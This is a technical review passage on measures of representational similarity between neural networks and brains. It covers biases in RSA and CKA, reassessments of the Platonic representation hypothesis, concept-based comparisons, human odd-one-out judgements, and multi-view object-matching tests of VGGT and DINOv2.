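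### Equally well learned, unequally represented

Networks can get low similarity scores even when they do the same tasks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of each input through separate outputs. The networks learned every feature well, so a failure to learn one could not explain any difference in how strongly the activations reflected them.

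In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. A multilayer perceptron, a network that passes its input through a few layers of connected units, learned both features perfectly.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. To do this, they predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value and compared the remaining error with the total variance. The follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

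Learning order partly explains why the easy feature accounts for more of the variance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance this feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

There are also more ways to compute a complex feature. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table shows two ways to compute it with two hidden units.

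| Inputs | Network 1: "at least one", "both" | Network 2: "only the first", "only the second" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its second unit from its first, and network 2 adds its two units. Both always give the right answer, but the correlation between their tables of Euclidean distances is −0.79. Network 1 has identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while network 2 has identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

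To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four inputs behind the hard feature, not just by the feature itself. The gap remained when the network learned both features together but disappeared when it learned the hard feature first.

A feature present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the ones output earlier usually explained more.

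The direction of the bias varies. Under some training settings, perceptrons represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. In the vision experiments, the researchers trained networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since it was the easiest feature to learn. In ResNets, which have extra connections that let information skip layers, shape explained the most, although colour was still the easiest to learn.

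Another experiment comes closer to testing object identity. Each image contained three objects, and the network had to classify one and report whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. Both kinds of network represented the single object's properties more strongly than whether the other two matched, although the difference was much smaller just before the output. A network may therefore compute whether two things match without much effect on the distances between its activations. However, the experiment tested matching properties rather than identity, and two different cars can have the same colour, texture and shape.

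### Why RSA groups the wrong networks together

Distances mostly reflect the features that explain the most variance, so RSA scores do too. Suppose a network represents an easy feature as 3 or −3 and a hard feature as 1 or −1. The four possible inputs form six pairs. We can compare this network with two others, one that represents only the easy feature and one that represents only the hard feature, each as 3 or −3.

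| Pairs of inputs that differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| The easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6.3 | 6 | 6 |

Each row of distances applies to two pairs. The network with both features has an RSA correlation of 0.998 with the easy-only network and −0.44 with the hard-only network, even though it can output either feature with perfect accuracy.

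Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained perceptrons on different pairs of features and compared the networks using Euclidean distance. Two networks that had both learned the same two hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same result.

The 2025 paper applies this to comparisons with brains, where researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the highest score a model could reasonably reach. They attribute the remaining variation to noise, but some of it could be important information that each brain represents in its own way. In Lampinen and colleagues' simulations, a network that computed several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than they matched each other. By the usual standard,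 it would have been an excellent model of them, although it did not solve any of their tasks.

One could object that "bias" is the wrong word, because networks that compute XOR in different ways really are different, and a measure that detects this is useful. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences are real, but reply that they still lead researchers to focus on only some of the features a system uses. They also give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is correct even though the patterns of activity look nothing like the quantities involved.

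*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks that solve a hard task with minimal resources share a core geometry, but that activity irrelevant to the task can dominate a raw RSA score and make equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. This fits what Braun and colleagues found in linear networks, where RSA reflected function only under constraints that determined a unique similarity matrix. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes removing the irrelevant activity before the comparison, which several procedures can do. But this would not by itself fix the problem in the example above, because the network needs both the easy and the hard feature for its task.

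### Random networks that look alike

Similar inputs can also produce misleading scores. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui and colleagues, shows this in the first layer of ResNet-18. The researchers made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between the random networks was 0.99. The CKA between the trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 was only 0.95, although these two should have been much more similar.

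Similar photographs get similar activations in early layers whatever the weights, so both networks' similarity tables resemble the table for the images themselves. Cui and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. They compute a similarity table K⁰ for the raw images, using the same formula as for the activations.
2. For each network's table K, they find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best. This multiple is α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².
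3. They subtract it, which leaves K − αK⁰.
4. For CKA, they remove any negative eigenvalues from the result and rescale it, because CKA needs a table that could have come from dot products. RSA with rank correlation does not need this step.
5. They compare the two remaining tables in the usual way.

For example, suppose that four pairs of images have input similarities of (1, 2, 3, 4), and that two networks give the same pairs similarities of (4, 3, 6, 8) and (3, 6, 13, 9). The cosine between the networks' lists is 0.94. The best-fitting multiples of the input list are 2 times the list for the first network and 3 times for the second. Subtracting these leaves (2, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, −3). The cosine between the remainders is 0, so all of the apparent agreement came from the inputs.

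In the ResNet demonstration, the correction lowered the score for the pair of random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and the score for the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair then scored higher, as expected.

The correction assumes that input similarity adds to whatever else the network represents. Cui and colleagues found that more complicated curves did not fit much better, but they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in deeper layers. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's helped in those layers, but it also removed what all the earlier layers had contributed.

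The correction also removes only what the pixels show directly, so it would probably not have exposed the networks that relied on a single pixel. Moving a dot a short distance changes the raw pixel values about as much as moving it a long distance, so K⁰ contains almost no information about how far apart the dots are.

CKA has another weakness that can produce high scores even when the inputs are not similar. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data, depending on the ratio of images to units. This happens because CKA includes the diagonal of each table, where every image is compared with itself. If a layer has many more units than there are images, random activation vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Both tables then have large values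 on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so they look the same. The score also barely changed when real brain data were shuffled so that responses no longer matched their images. A debiased version of CKA avoids this problem. The bias may have contributed to the score of 0.99 in Cui and colleagues' first demonstration, which used only 20 images.

### Tests that grade the measures

Cui and colleagues then tested CKA and RSA, with and without their correction, on several problems with known answers. In the first, a correct measure should give networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 a higher similarity score than random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to a trained network's weights or by shuffling those weights.

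The second problem used six copies of a trained network with increasing amounts of noise in their weights. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to copies with less noise when comparing them with the original. The test used ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 19 kinds of distorted images. The table shows how often each measure gave a clear and correct answer, averaged over the parts of the network.

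| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs against random pairs (added noise) | 24% | 50% | 2% | 25% |
| Trained pairs against random pairs (shuffled weights) | 41% | 51% | 15% | 26% |
| Order of noisy copies, one kind of image | 65% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Order of noisy copies, 19 kinds of image | 18% | 29% | 16% | 23% |

The correction helped in every row, but the ranking of the uncorrected measures depended on the test. CKA was much better than RSA at recognising trained pairs, while RSA was better at ordering the noisy copies on one kind of image. Results also differed greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA recognised every trained pair, while ordinary CKA recognised none or 28%, depending on the type of random network. In the last two blocks, no measure recognised any.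 Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different classes may actually differ at that depth, in which case the answer assumed by the test would be wrong for those blocks.

A third test was based on the assumption that further training on unfamiliar material should change a network more than training on familiar material. The researchers measured how different two kinds of material were by training a separate classifier to tell them apart. For photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, the rank correlation between the similarity of the material and the similarity of the networks was 0.80 with CKA and 0.90 with corrected CKA. For sentences in four languages, it was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Each set had only four kinds of material, so a few changes in ranking can change the correlation a lot.

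The last test used behaviour as the standard. It checked whether, among 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those more similar to the most accurate one also had more similar accuracy on distorted images. The average rank correlation was only 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for the corrected version. Even a measure that detects random networks well may therefore be a weak predictor of how well a network will perform.

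Accuracy is a weak standard for shared concepts because two networks can each be right 90% of the time and make completely different mistakes. The pixel networks were also highly accurate on images with the pixels, so a measure that rated them as similar to the normal network would pass a test based on accuracy but fail one based on the features the networks use.

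## Comparisons among trained models and with human judgements

In observational comparisons, researchers show existing models the same pictures and score how well the models agree with one another or with people. These comparisons cover the models that people actually use, but lack the control of experiments with planted answers. Researchers often read agreement as evidence of shared concepts, though it can also come from chance or from features that happen to occur together in the chosen pictures.

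### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare photographs and captions to these shadows, and argue that a good enough model of either should recover the world behind them.

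The hypothesis holds that capable models become more alike and that what they share reflects the world. Similarity scores can test only the first claim, because capable models could all share the same distortion.

The main measure is mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mKNN. For each picture i, one lists the k pictures whose vectors are closest to it in model X, does the same in model Y, and counts how many pictures are on both lists:

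mKNN = average over all i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

For example, if the two lists of ten neighbours for a photograph of car A have three pictures in common, that photograph contributes 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and data. Among models that did well on more of the tasks in a standard set of vision tasks, the same photographs of places were more often neighbours. The researchers then compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. CLIP, a vision model whose training includes text, matched the language models most closely, but less so after further training on ImageNet labels.

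Training on more tasks may make models' representations converge, because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Larger models may also be more likely to find the best of the remaining representations. But capable models also tend to have similar training data, which could make them alike for reasons that have little to do with reality.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors capture different information. Touch, for instance, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Similarly, if a caption does not mention the scratch that distinguishes car A from car B, a language model given only that caption cannot represent the scratch, so its agreement with a vision model cannot depend on it.

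*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the models are supposed to converge on, and that the activations depend on the test inputs as well as on the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that methods based on covariance cannot determine whether a state represents one thing or any of several things that produce it, which is known as the disjunction problem. The shape and texture networks illustrated this difficulty, and comparing more models does not remove it if shape and texture still occur together.

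### How chance raises the scores

Judging what models share requires knowing what score unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons larger models can score higher by chance.

One is width, the number of coordinates in each activation vector. The bias in standard CKA from comparing each picture with itself grows with width. If the vectors are independent and all d coordinates have the same variance, the expected CKA for n pictures is roughly d/(d + n). The expected mKNN is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, the chance levels are:

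| Width of both layers | CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level for CKA. But CKA can also be inflated when the networks are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that two representations with a true CKA of, say, 0.25 can have a measured CKA close to 1 if the vectors are wide enough and the number of pictures stays fixed. In their simulations, RSA with rank correlation had a chance level near zero at every width.

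The other reason is that deeper models have more opportunities to get a high score by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of four would be about 1.0 above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller.

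Comparisons with people can also involve searching for the best-performing layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* used each model's best-performing layer in its main analyses. This was always the final layer in the convolutional networks it tested, but a middle layer in vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data:

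1. They compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. They shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with a random caption, using the same shuffle for all layers.
3. They compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. They repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
5. They convert the original score T to (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if T is below τ.

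A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2. Two pairs of models can therefore have equal raw scores that exceed chance by very different amounts.

Shuffling removes only the agreement expected if the two models were unrelated. If both models group pictures by background, the shuffled data will not show that agreement, so it will count as real.

### How precisely a score can be estimated

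A related problem is that researchers estimate similarity from limited samples of pictures and, in brains, of neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard calculations are biased upward because they compare each picture with itself and each unit with itself.

Leaving these comparisons out does not fully correct CKA. CKA is a ratio, and even if its numerator and denominator are each right on average, their ratio can still be biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate CKA without bias from a finite sample. They instead study centered kernel distance (CKD), whose square does have an unbiased estimator. CKA is the cosine similarity between two centred similarity tables, and CKD is the distance between them after dividing each table by its number of units.

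They also prove a limit on how much the estimate varies between samples. With M pictures, and with N₁ and N₂ units from the two systems,

variance ≤ C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

C is a constant that depends on how extreme the responses can be. If researchers show 1,000 pictures and record 100 neurons in each of two brains, ε is 0.021. Using 10,000 pictures would only reduce it to 0.0201, but recording 200 neurons in each brain would reduce it to 0.011. More pictures therefore can't make up for too few neurons. The bound does not get worse as the pictures become more complex, so a reliable estimate does not require an enormous number of them.

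Xiong and colleagues criticise corrections based on an empirical zero point, such as the one Gröger and colleagues use, for not removing the bias that comes from sampling pictures and units. They still recommend a method such as a permutation test, which relies on shuffling, for checking whether CKD is exactly zero, because the usual error estimates are unreliable at zero.

A precise similarity estimate is not necessarily valid, because it can still reflect a confound. CKD also changes if one network's activations all double, even though a later layer could cancel the change.

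### What survived the reassessments

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. They used 204 model pairs, including versions of DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
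| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence in overall geometry "largely disappears", while convergence in neighbourhoods remains. For linear CKA, however, the trend weakens to a correlation of 0.45 but does not disappear. The exact figures are uncertain because the 204 pairs include only 12 language models. Debiased CKA already corrects for most of the effect of width, which suggests that the search over layers also contributed to the trend originally found with debiased CKA.

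After calibration, all 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but CKA no longer rose so clearly with capability. Huh and colleagues used mKNN for their main results, so those results largely hold up. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because two models with the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbours.

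They also report that the models did not agree on how close the neighbours are, because a version of CKA that counts only very small distances showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. But this measure may be too narrow to detect agreement. At its narrowest setting, two vectors that are 1 apart have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, practically zero. If most pictures are that far apart, the table of similarities contains little except each picture's similarity to itself.

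You, Jang and colleagues (2026) run a more controlled test in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the pictures without forming a loop. If a collection has a tight group of cars and a tight group of boats, a car's ten nearest neighbours may all be cars, but the tree must include a link between the groups. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

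On the same kind of data, with 204 model pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree also reflects local structure. If no two distances are equal, it includes the link between each picture and its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 pictures, at least 512 of the 1,023 links are of this kind, so the new score partly measures the same thing as mKNN. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may connect nearby pictures and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

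They then added distances to both measures. A link that two models share has a length in each model, d_X and d_Y, which they express relative to the typical larger distances in that model. The link counts as

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. (This τ is not the threshold used in calibration.) The table shows what this means for a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and how much of the original agreement remained on average.

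| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test can only lower the weights, so some decline is inevitable. For both measures, the rise with capability also weakened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Comparisons between videos and text showed the same pattern across 143 pairs of models. The main difference therefore seems to be between agreeing on which pictures belong near each other and agreeing on how near they are, rather than between local and global structure.

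If a concept is a position in a space of distances, and the exact distances determine its content, then better models are converging on shared concepts much less clearly than their lists of neighbours suggest. The evidence for convergence is stronger if a concept only requires grouping the right things together.

### Convergence in what models do

Shared neighbours show little about whether two models use their activations in the same way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested this for world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. It used model stitching, which passes one model's activations through a simple learned map into the later part of another model. For several pairs of good models, the combined system could still plan successfully.

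*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the vectors that most increase a model's tendency to produce each output, which is a word for a language model and a class for an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one language model's vectors onto another's, including those for the other words. When the researchers rotated a word's vector and put it into the text input of an image generator, the object in the generated picture changed.

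A rotation preserves distances, so this finding seems to support a shared geometry more strongly than the one by You and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because the distances between word vectors can be similar in two models even if the distances between activations for individual pictures are not. This finding is evidence about categories only, because the vectors stand for words and classes, and a vocabulary has an entry for "car" but none for car A.

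### Comparing concepts instead of whole geometries

A single score does not identify what two models have in common. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, try to find out by splitting activations into parts that people can inspect. For one class, such as blue jays, their procedure is as follows:

1. They collect the images that either model classifies as blue jays and cut them into smaller pieces.
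2. They put each model's activations for these pieces into a table A, with one row for each piece.
3. They approximate the table as A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a "concept" vector, and U gives the strength of each concept in each piece.
4. They look at the pieces in which a concept is strongest. One concept might be strongest for blue jay tails and another for sky.
5. They train a linear regression to predict the first model's concept strengths from the second model's activations.
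6. They correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones. A high correlation means that the second model contains the information in that concept.

They also predict each model's concepts from its own activations, which gives a baseline for how well the regression can do. To check whether a difference matters, they replace a concept's real strengths with the predicted ones, rebuild the activations and see whether the classification changes.

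They applied the method to four pairs of networks. In two pairs, one network was clearly more accurate than the other, such as a large vision transformer compared with a small one. The networks in each of the other two pairs were about equally accurate, which makes it possible to look for differences in representation between networks that perform similarly.

This is more informative than CKA because a researcher can see that two models share "sky" but not "blue jay tail". It can also show that both models identify the bird partly by its background, at least if the researcher recognises the background in the pictures.

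The method adds the assumption that activations are sums of concept vectors and that the extracted vectors are the right ones. In the two-car model, front and side photographs of A and B give four activation vectors. One set of four concepts that reproduces them exactly is "front", "side", "car A" and "car B". Another has one concept for each photograph, and so no separate concept for car A. A preference for using few concepts per photograph would favour the second set, because each photograph then needs one concept instead of two. A larger collection helps, since ten cars seen from ten angles would give 100 photographs, and 20 concepts would be too few to have one for each. But the researcher still chooses how many concepts to extract.

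Kondapaneni and colleagues define a visual concept as the "equivalence class of images that produce similar activation patterns". This definition assumes part of what similarity scores are supposed to show, because any group of images that produce similar activations counts as a concept. Similarity is also not transitive, so it does not by itself divide images into equivalence classes.

Many newer methods extract concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of entries in a large dictionary. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, argue that researchers who compare models this way often use the same words for different goals. They distinguish two of these goals:

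- Translation means that one can encode an input with the first model's dictionary, decode the result with the second model's dictionary, and get the second model's activations.
- Concept consistency means that the same concepts are active in both models for the same input.

Successful translation between two models does not show that the same concepts are active in both, unless each activation vector has only one possible code. In a large dictionary, a vector may have several. Suppose that two models share a dictionary with entries for "front", "side", "car A" and "car B", and for each of the four photographs. One model might encode the front photograph of car A as "front" plus "car A", while the other uses the entry for that photograph. Both codes decode to the same vector, so translation works perfectly even though the active concepts differ.

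Dhimoila and colleagues found that this gap also occurs in practice. Training for either translation or consistent concepts did not reliably produce the other. Matching only the overall distributions of activations also failed to match individual inputs on real data, but knowing the correct pairs for 1% of the data fixed this.

They also tested whether their alignment score reflects what people see. Participants looked at the pictures that most activated a concept in one model, then chose which of two other sets came from the matching concept in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for concepts with good alignment scores as for concepts from models trained without any alignment. If people were right half the time for the models trained without alignment, they would be right about 73% of the time for the concepts with good scores.

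This supports the score as a measure of concepts that people can recognise. But it does not independently support the Platonic hypothesis, because the framework assumes a version of it: that separately trained models recover the same space of concepts. The training also pushes the dictionaries to match. Testing convergence would require extracting the concepts without that pressure and checking whether they still match.

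### Odd-one-out judgements

Researchers estimate how similar people find things from the choices people make, because people don't have activation vectors that can be compared directly. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. If the pictures show a car, a van and a banana, someone who picks the banana has treated the car and the van as the most similar pair.

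The similarity of two pictures is the probability that people keep them together, averaged over different third pictures. If people see the car and the van with ten different third pictures and keep them together eight times, the estimate is 0.8. Random choices would give 1/3. The estimate depends on which third pictures are used. If they were all cars, people would probably reject the van much more often.

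With 1,854 pictures, there are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so nobody can collect them all. Researchers instead give each picture a short list of numbers and adjust these to predict the choices they do have. In a common model, the similarity s of two pictures is the dot product of their lists, and the probability of keeping pictures i and j together, and rejecting k, is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

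If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Once the numbers predict the known choices well, they also give similarities for pairs that people rarely or never saw together.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this approach to compare people with an ImageNet-trained VGG-16. The human data were 4.7 million choices about 1,854 pictures, each of a different kind of object. For the network, they used 13 pictures of each kind, or 24,102 pictures, and took activations from the layer just before the output. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they computed the dot product of the activations for each pair and counted the picture outside the pair with the highest dot product as the odd one out.

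They then found a set of dimensions that predicted each system's choices. A picture's values on these dimensions could not be negative, and the method favoured using few dimensions for each picture, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. People's choices required 68 dimensions, which captured about 83% of the variation in similarity, and the network's required 70, which captured about 84%.

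The network and humans have similar numbers of dimensions, but the dimensions differ. Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly about meaning, such as "food", or mixed. Most human dimensions were about meaning. The network had many more visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks that the experts rated. An analysis using a text model showed a similar difference, so the difference probably does not just reflect the two raters' opinions.

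The researchers also checked whether the network's dimensions matched their labels. They located the parts of a picture that affected each dimension, generated new pictures that strongly activated it, and changed the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. The results mostly fitted the labels. However, when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, they found substantial differences that the labels had not revealed.

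A person and a network can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, a person might group a frog with a lizard because both are animals, while a network might group them because both are green. A score based on matching choices would count this as agreement.

### Training models to agree with people

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2025, tries to increase the agreement instead of only measuring it. The aim is for a model's similarities to reflect both broad divisions, such as between animals and vehicles, and finer ones within them. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

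1. The researchers fit a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out choices.
2. They apply the teacher to ImageNet pictures and group its activations into meaningful categories. This lets them generate as many artificial similarity judgements as they want.
3. They train other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities.

On test data from the same collection of human choices, the teacher picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and the researchers estimated that the highest possible score was 66.67%, given how much people disagree. The teacher's improvement over guessing was therefore about 85% of the largest improvement possible.

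The students' scores improved by 21% to 74% relative to their starting scores. A relative improvement of 50%, for example, would raise a model from 40% to 60%. Some students had originally learned from captions, others from labels and others from images alone, so the method does not depend on one kind of training.

The improved scores show that quite different networks can represent much of the similarity structure behind human choices. A student could do this with features that people don't use, much as Dujmović and colleagues' single-pixel networks matched human brain recordings. The scores are also not evidence that models naturally converge on human concepts, because the students learned from a teacher that had learned from people.

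Agreement between a model and people on odd-one-out choices is good evidence that the model has graded category structure. If a model reliably picks the banana from a set of a car, a van and a banana, and makes similar choices across thousands of other objects, it orders those objects by similarity in roughly the way people do. The evidence applies to the pictures in the sample, and it is stronger when objects with similar meanings don't also share colour, shape or background.

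The human choices that Mahner and colleagues used involve one picture of each kind of object, so no trial contained two views of the same car or two different cars of the same model. Agreement with these choices is therefore not evidence that a network can tell individuals apart. A network could agree with people on every trial and still give two cars of the same model identical activations. Tests of individual identity need more than one view of the same object.

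## Tests of whether models match one object across viewpoints

Several studies have tested whether models can match an object across viewpoints. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers get an answer out of the model.

### The three-image task

Bonnen and colleagues used the odd-one-out task, a standard design from cognitive science, with two views of object A and one image of object B. Picking the image with the lowest average similarity to the other two always selects the one outside the most similar pair.

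How much a correct choice reveals depends on what image B shows. Suppose that the two images of A show a car from the front and from the side:

| Image B | Choice based on category | Choice based on viewpoint | Choice based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat from the front | B (correct) | Side view of A (wrong) | B (correct) |
| Another car from the front | No preference | Side view of A (wrong) | B (correct) |
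| Another car from behind | No preference | No preference | B (correct) |

The boat is too easy to reject because an observer can rule it out by category alone. When B is another car seen from the front, category doesn't help and viewpoint favours the wrong answer, as it did in the two-car model. If the viewpoints vary at random over many trials, an observer can do well only by using a property that differs between the cars and stays the same as the camera moves. Shape meets this condition, but so does colour, so the test works best when the objects are the same colour.

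In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024), Bonnen, Fu and colleagues turned this design into a benchmark of over 2,000 image sets. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Some sets show common objects such as chairs, while others show computer-generated "nonsense" shapes, which have no familiar category that could reveal the answer. People outperformed DINOv2, CLIP and MAE "by a wide margin", though human and model performance were correlated.

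### Scores for people, VGGT and DINOv2

In 2026, Bonnen and colleagues used this benchmark to test VGGT and other models that learn from several views of a scene. They did not train any of the models on the task. They also analysed 25,000 trials from more than 300 people. Each person had six practice trials with feedback and 150 main trials without it. No object appeared in more than one trial, so people could not learn to recognise particular objects.

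Chance performance differs between parts of the benchmark, so they rescaled accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

An observer who knew the answer on 30% of trials and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. The last column below converts the scores back to ordinary accuracy on three-choice trials, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Observer | Normalised accuracy | Standard error | Accuracy with three choices |
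|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 3.0 | 86% |
| VGGT | 83.0% | 3.7 | 89% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 4.9 | 52% |

These scores are averages over 21 combinations of dataset and condition. The difference between people and VGGT was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), while VGGT's lead over DINOv2 was far larger than the uncertainty in either score. Larger single-image models did not close the gap. DINOv2-giant, the best of the DINOv2, CLIP and MAE models, reached about half of human accuracy.

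Multi-view training does not guarantee human-level 3D perception, although Bonnen and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient. They also tested DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, which learn from multiple views, and none reached human level, so something else about VGGT must matter. They chose VGGT for their main analyses because it did best on this benchmark, so its score may slightly overstate its ability.

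### What the 54-point gap compares

It is tempting to read the gap as showing that VGGT's activations represent individual objects and DINOv2's do not. But the two scores differ in more than the model:

| | DINOv2-Large | VGGT |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Single images | Several views of each scene, with depth and camera positions |
| Encoding | Each image separately | Two images together |
| Score for a pair | Cosine similarity | Confidence in predicted depth |

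VGGT's confidence comes from its training. For every pixel, the model predicts a depth and a confidence Σ in that depth. If e is the error in the prediction and α is a fixed number, the training penalty is roughly

Σe − α log Σ

The first term raises the penalty for confident mistakes, and the second lowers the penalty as confidence increases. For a given expected error e, the penalty is lowest when the confidence Σ equals α/e, so halving e doubles the best confidence.

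A second image can make an object's depth easier to work out, but only if it shows the same object. Bonnen and colleagues therefore expected VGGT's depth predictions to have higher confidence scores for matching pairs. They encoded each pair of images together, averaged the confidence over the pixels, and picked the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out. The score estimates how accurate the depth predictions are, so it is only an indirect sign of identity.

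VGGT's design suggests that much of the gap comes from how the researchers got answers from the models. Its first stage is DINOv2-Large, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as frozen, so VGGT's training did not change it. If so, DINOv2's patch vectors are VGGT's only source of information about the images, and they must contain enough information to solve most of the trials. DINOv2's low score then shows that cosine similarity fails to extract it.

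### Cosine similarity inside VGGT

Bonnen and colleagues also computed cosine similarities at each of the 24 layers that follow DINOv2 in VGGT. In later layers, the two views of A became more similar, while A and B became less similar. Training and joint encoding can therefore make cosine similarity a better indicator of which images show the same object.

It is hard to say how much better. For each layer, the researchers plot how often the two views of A were more similar to each other than A was to B, but they don't give a number in the text to compare with the 83.0% from confidence. The chance rates also differ, since guessing would be right half the time on this comparison instead of a third of the time.

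VGGT encodes the two images jointly and exchanges information between them, so A's activations depend on whether the other image shows A again or B. The cosine similarity therefore partly reflects the result of a comparison the model has already made. A different test is needed to show whether VGGT represents a car similarly from the front and from the side when it processes each photograph alone.

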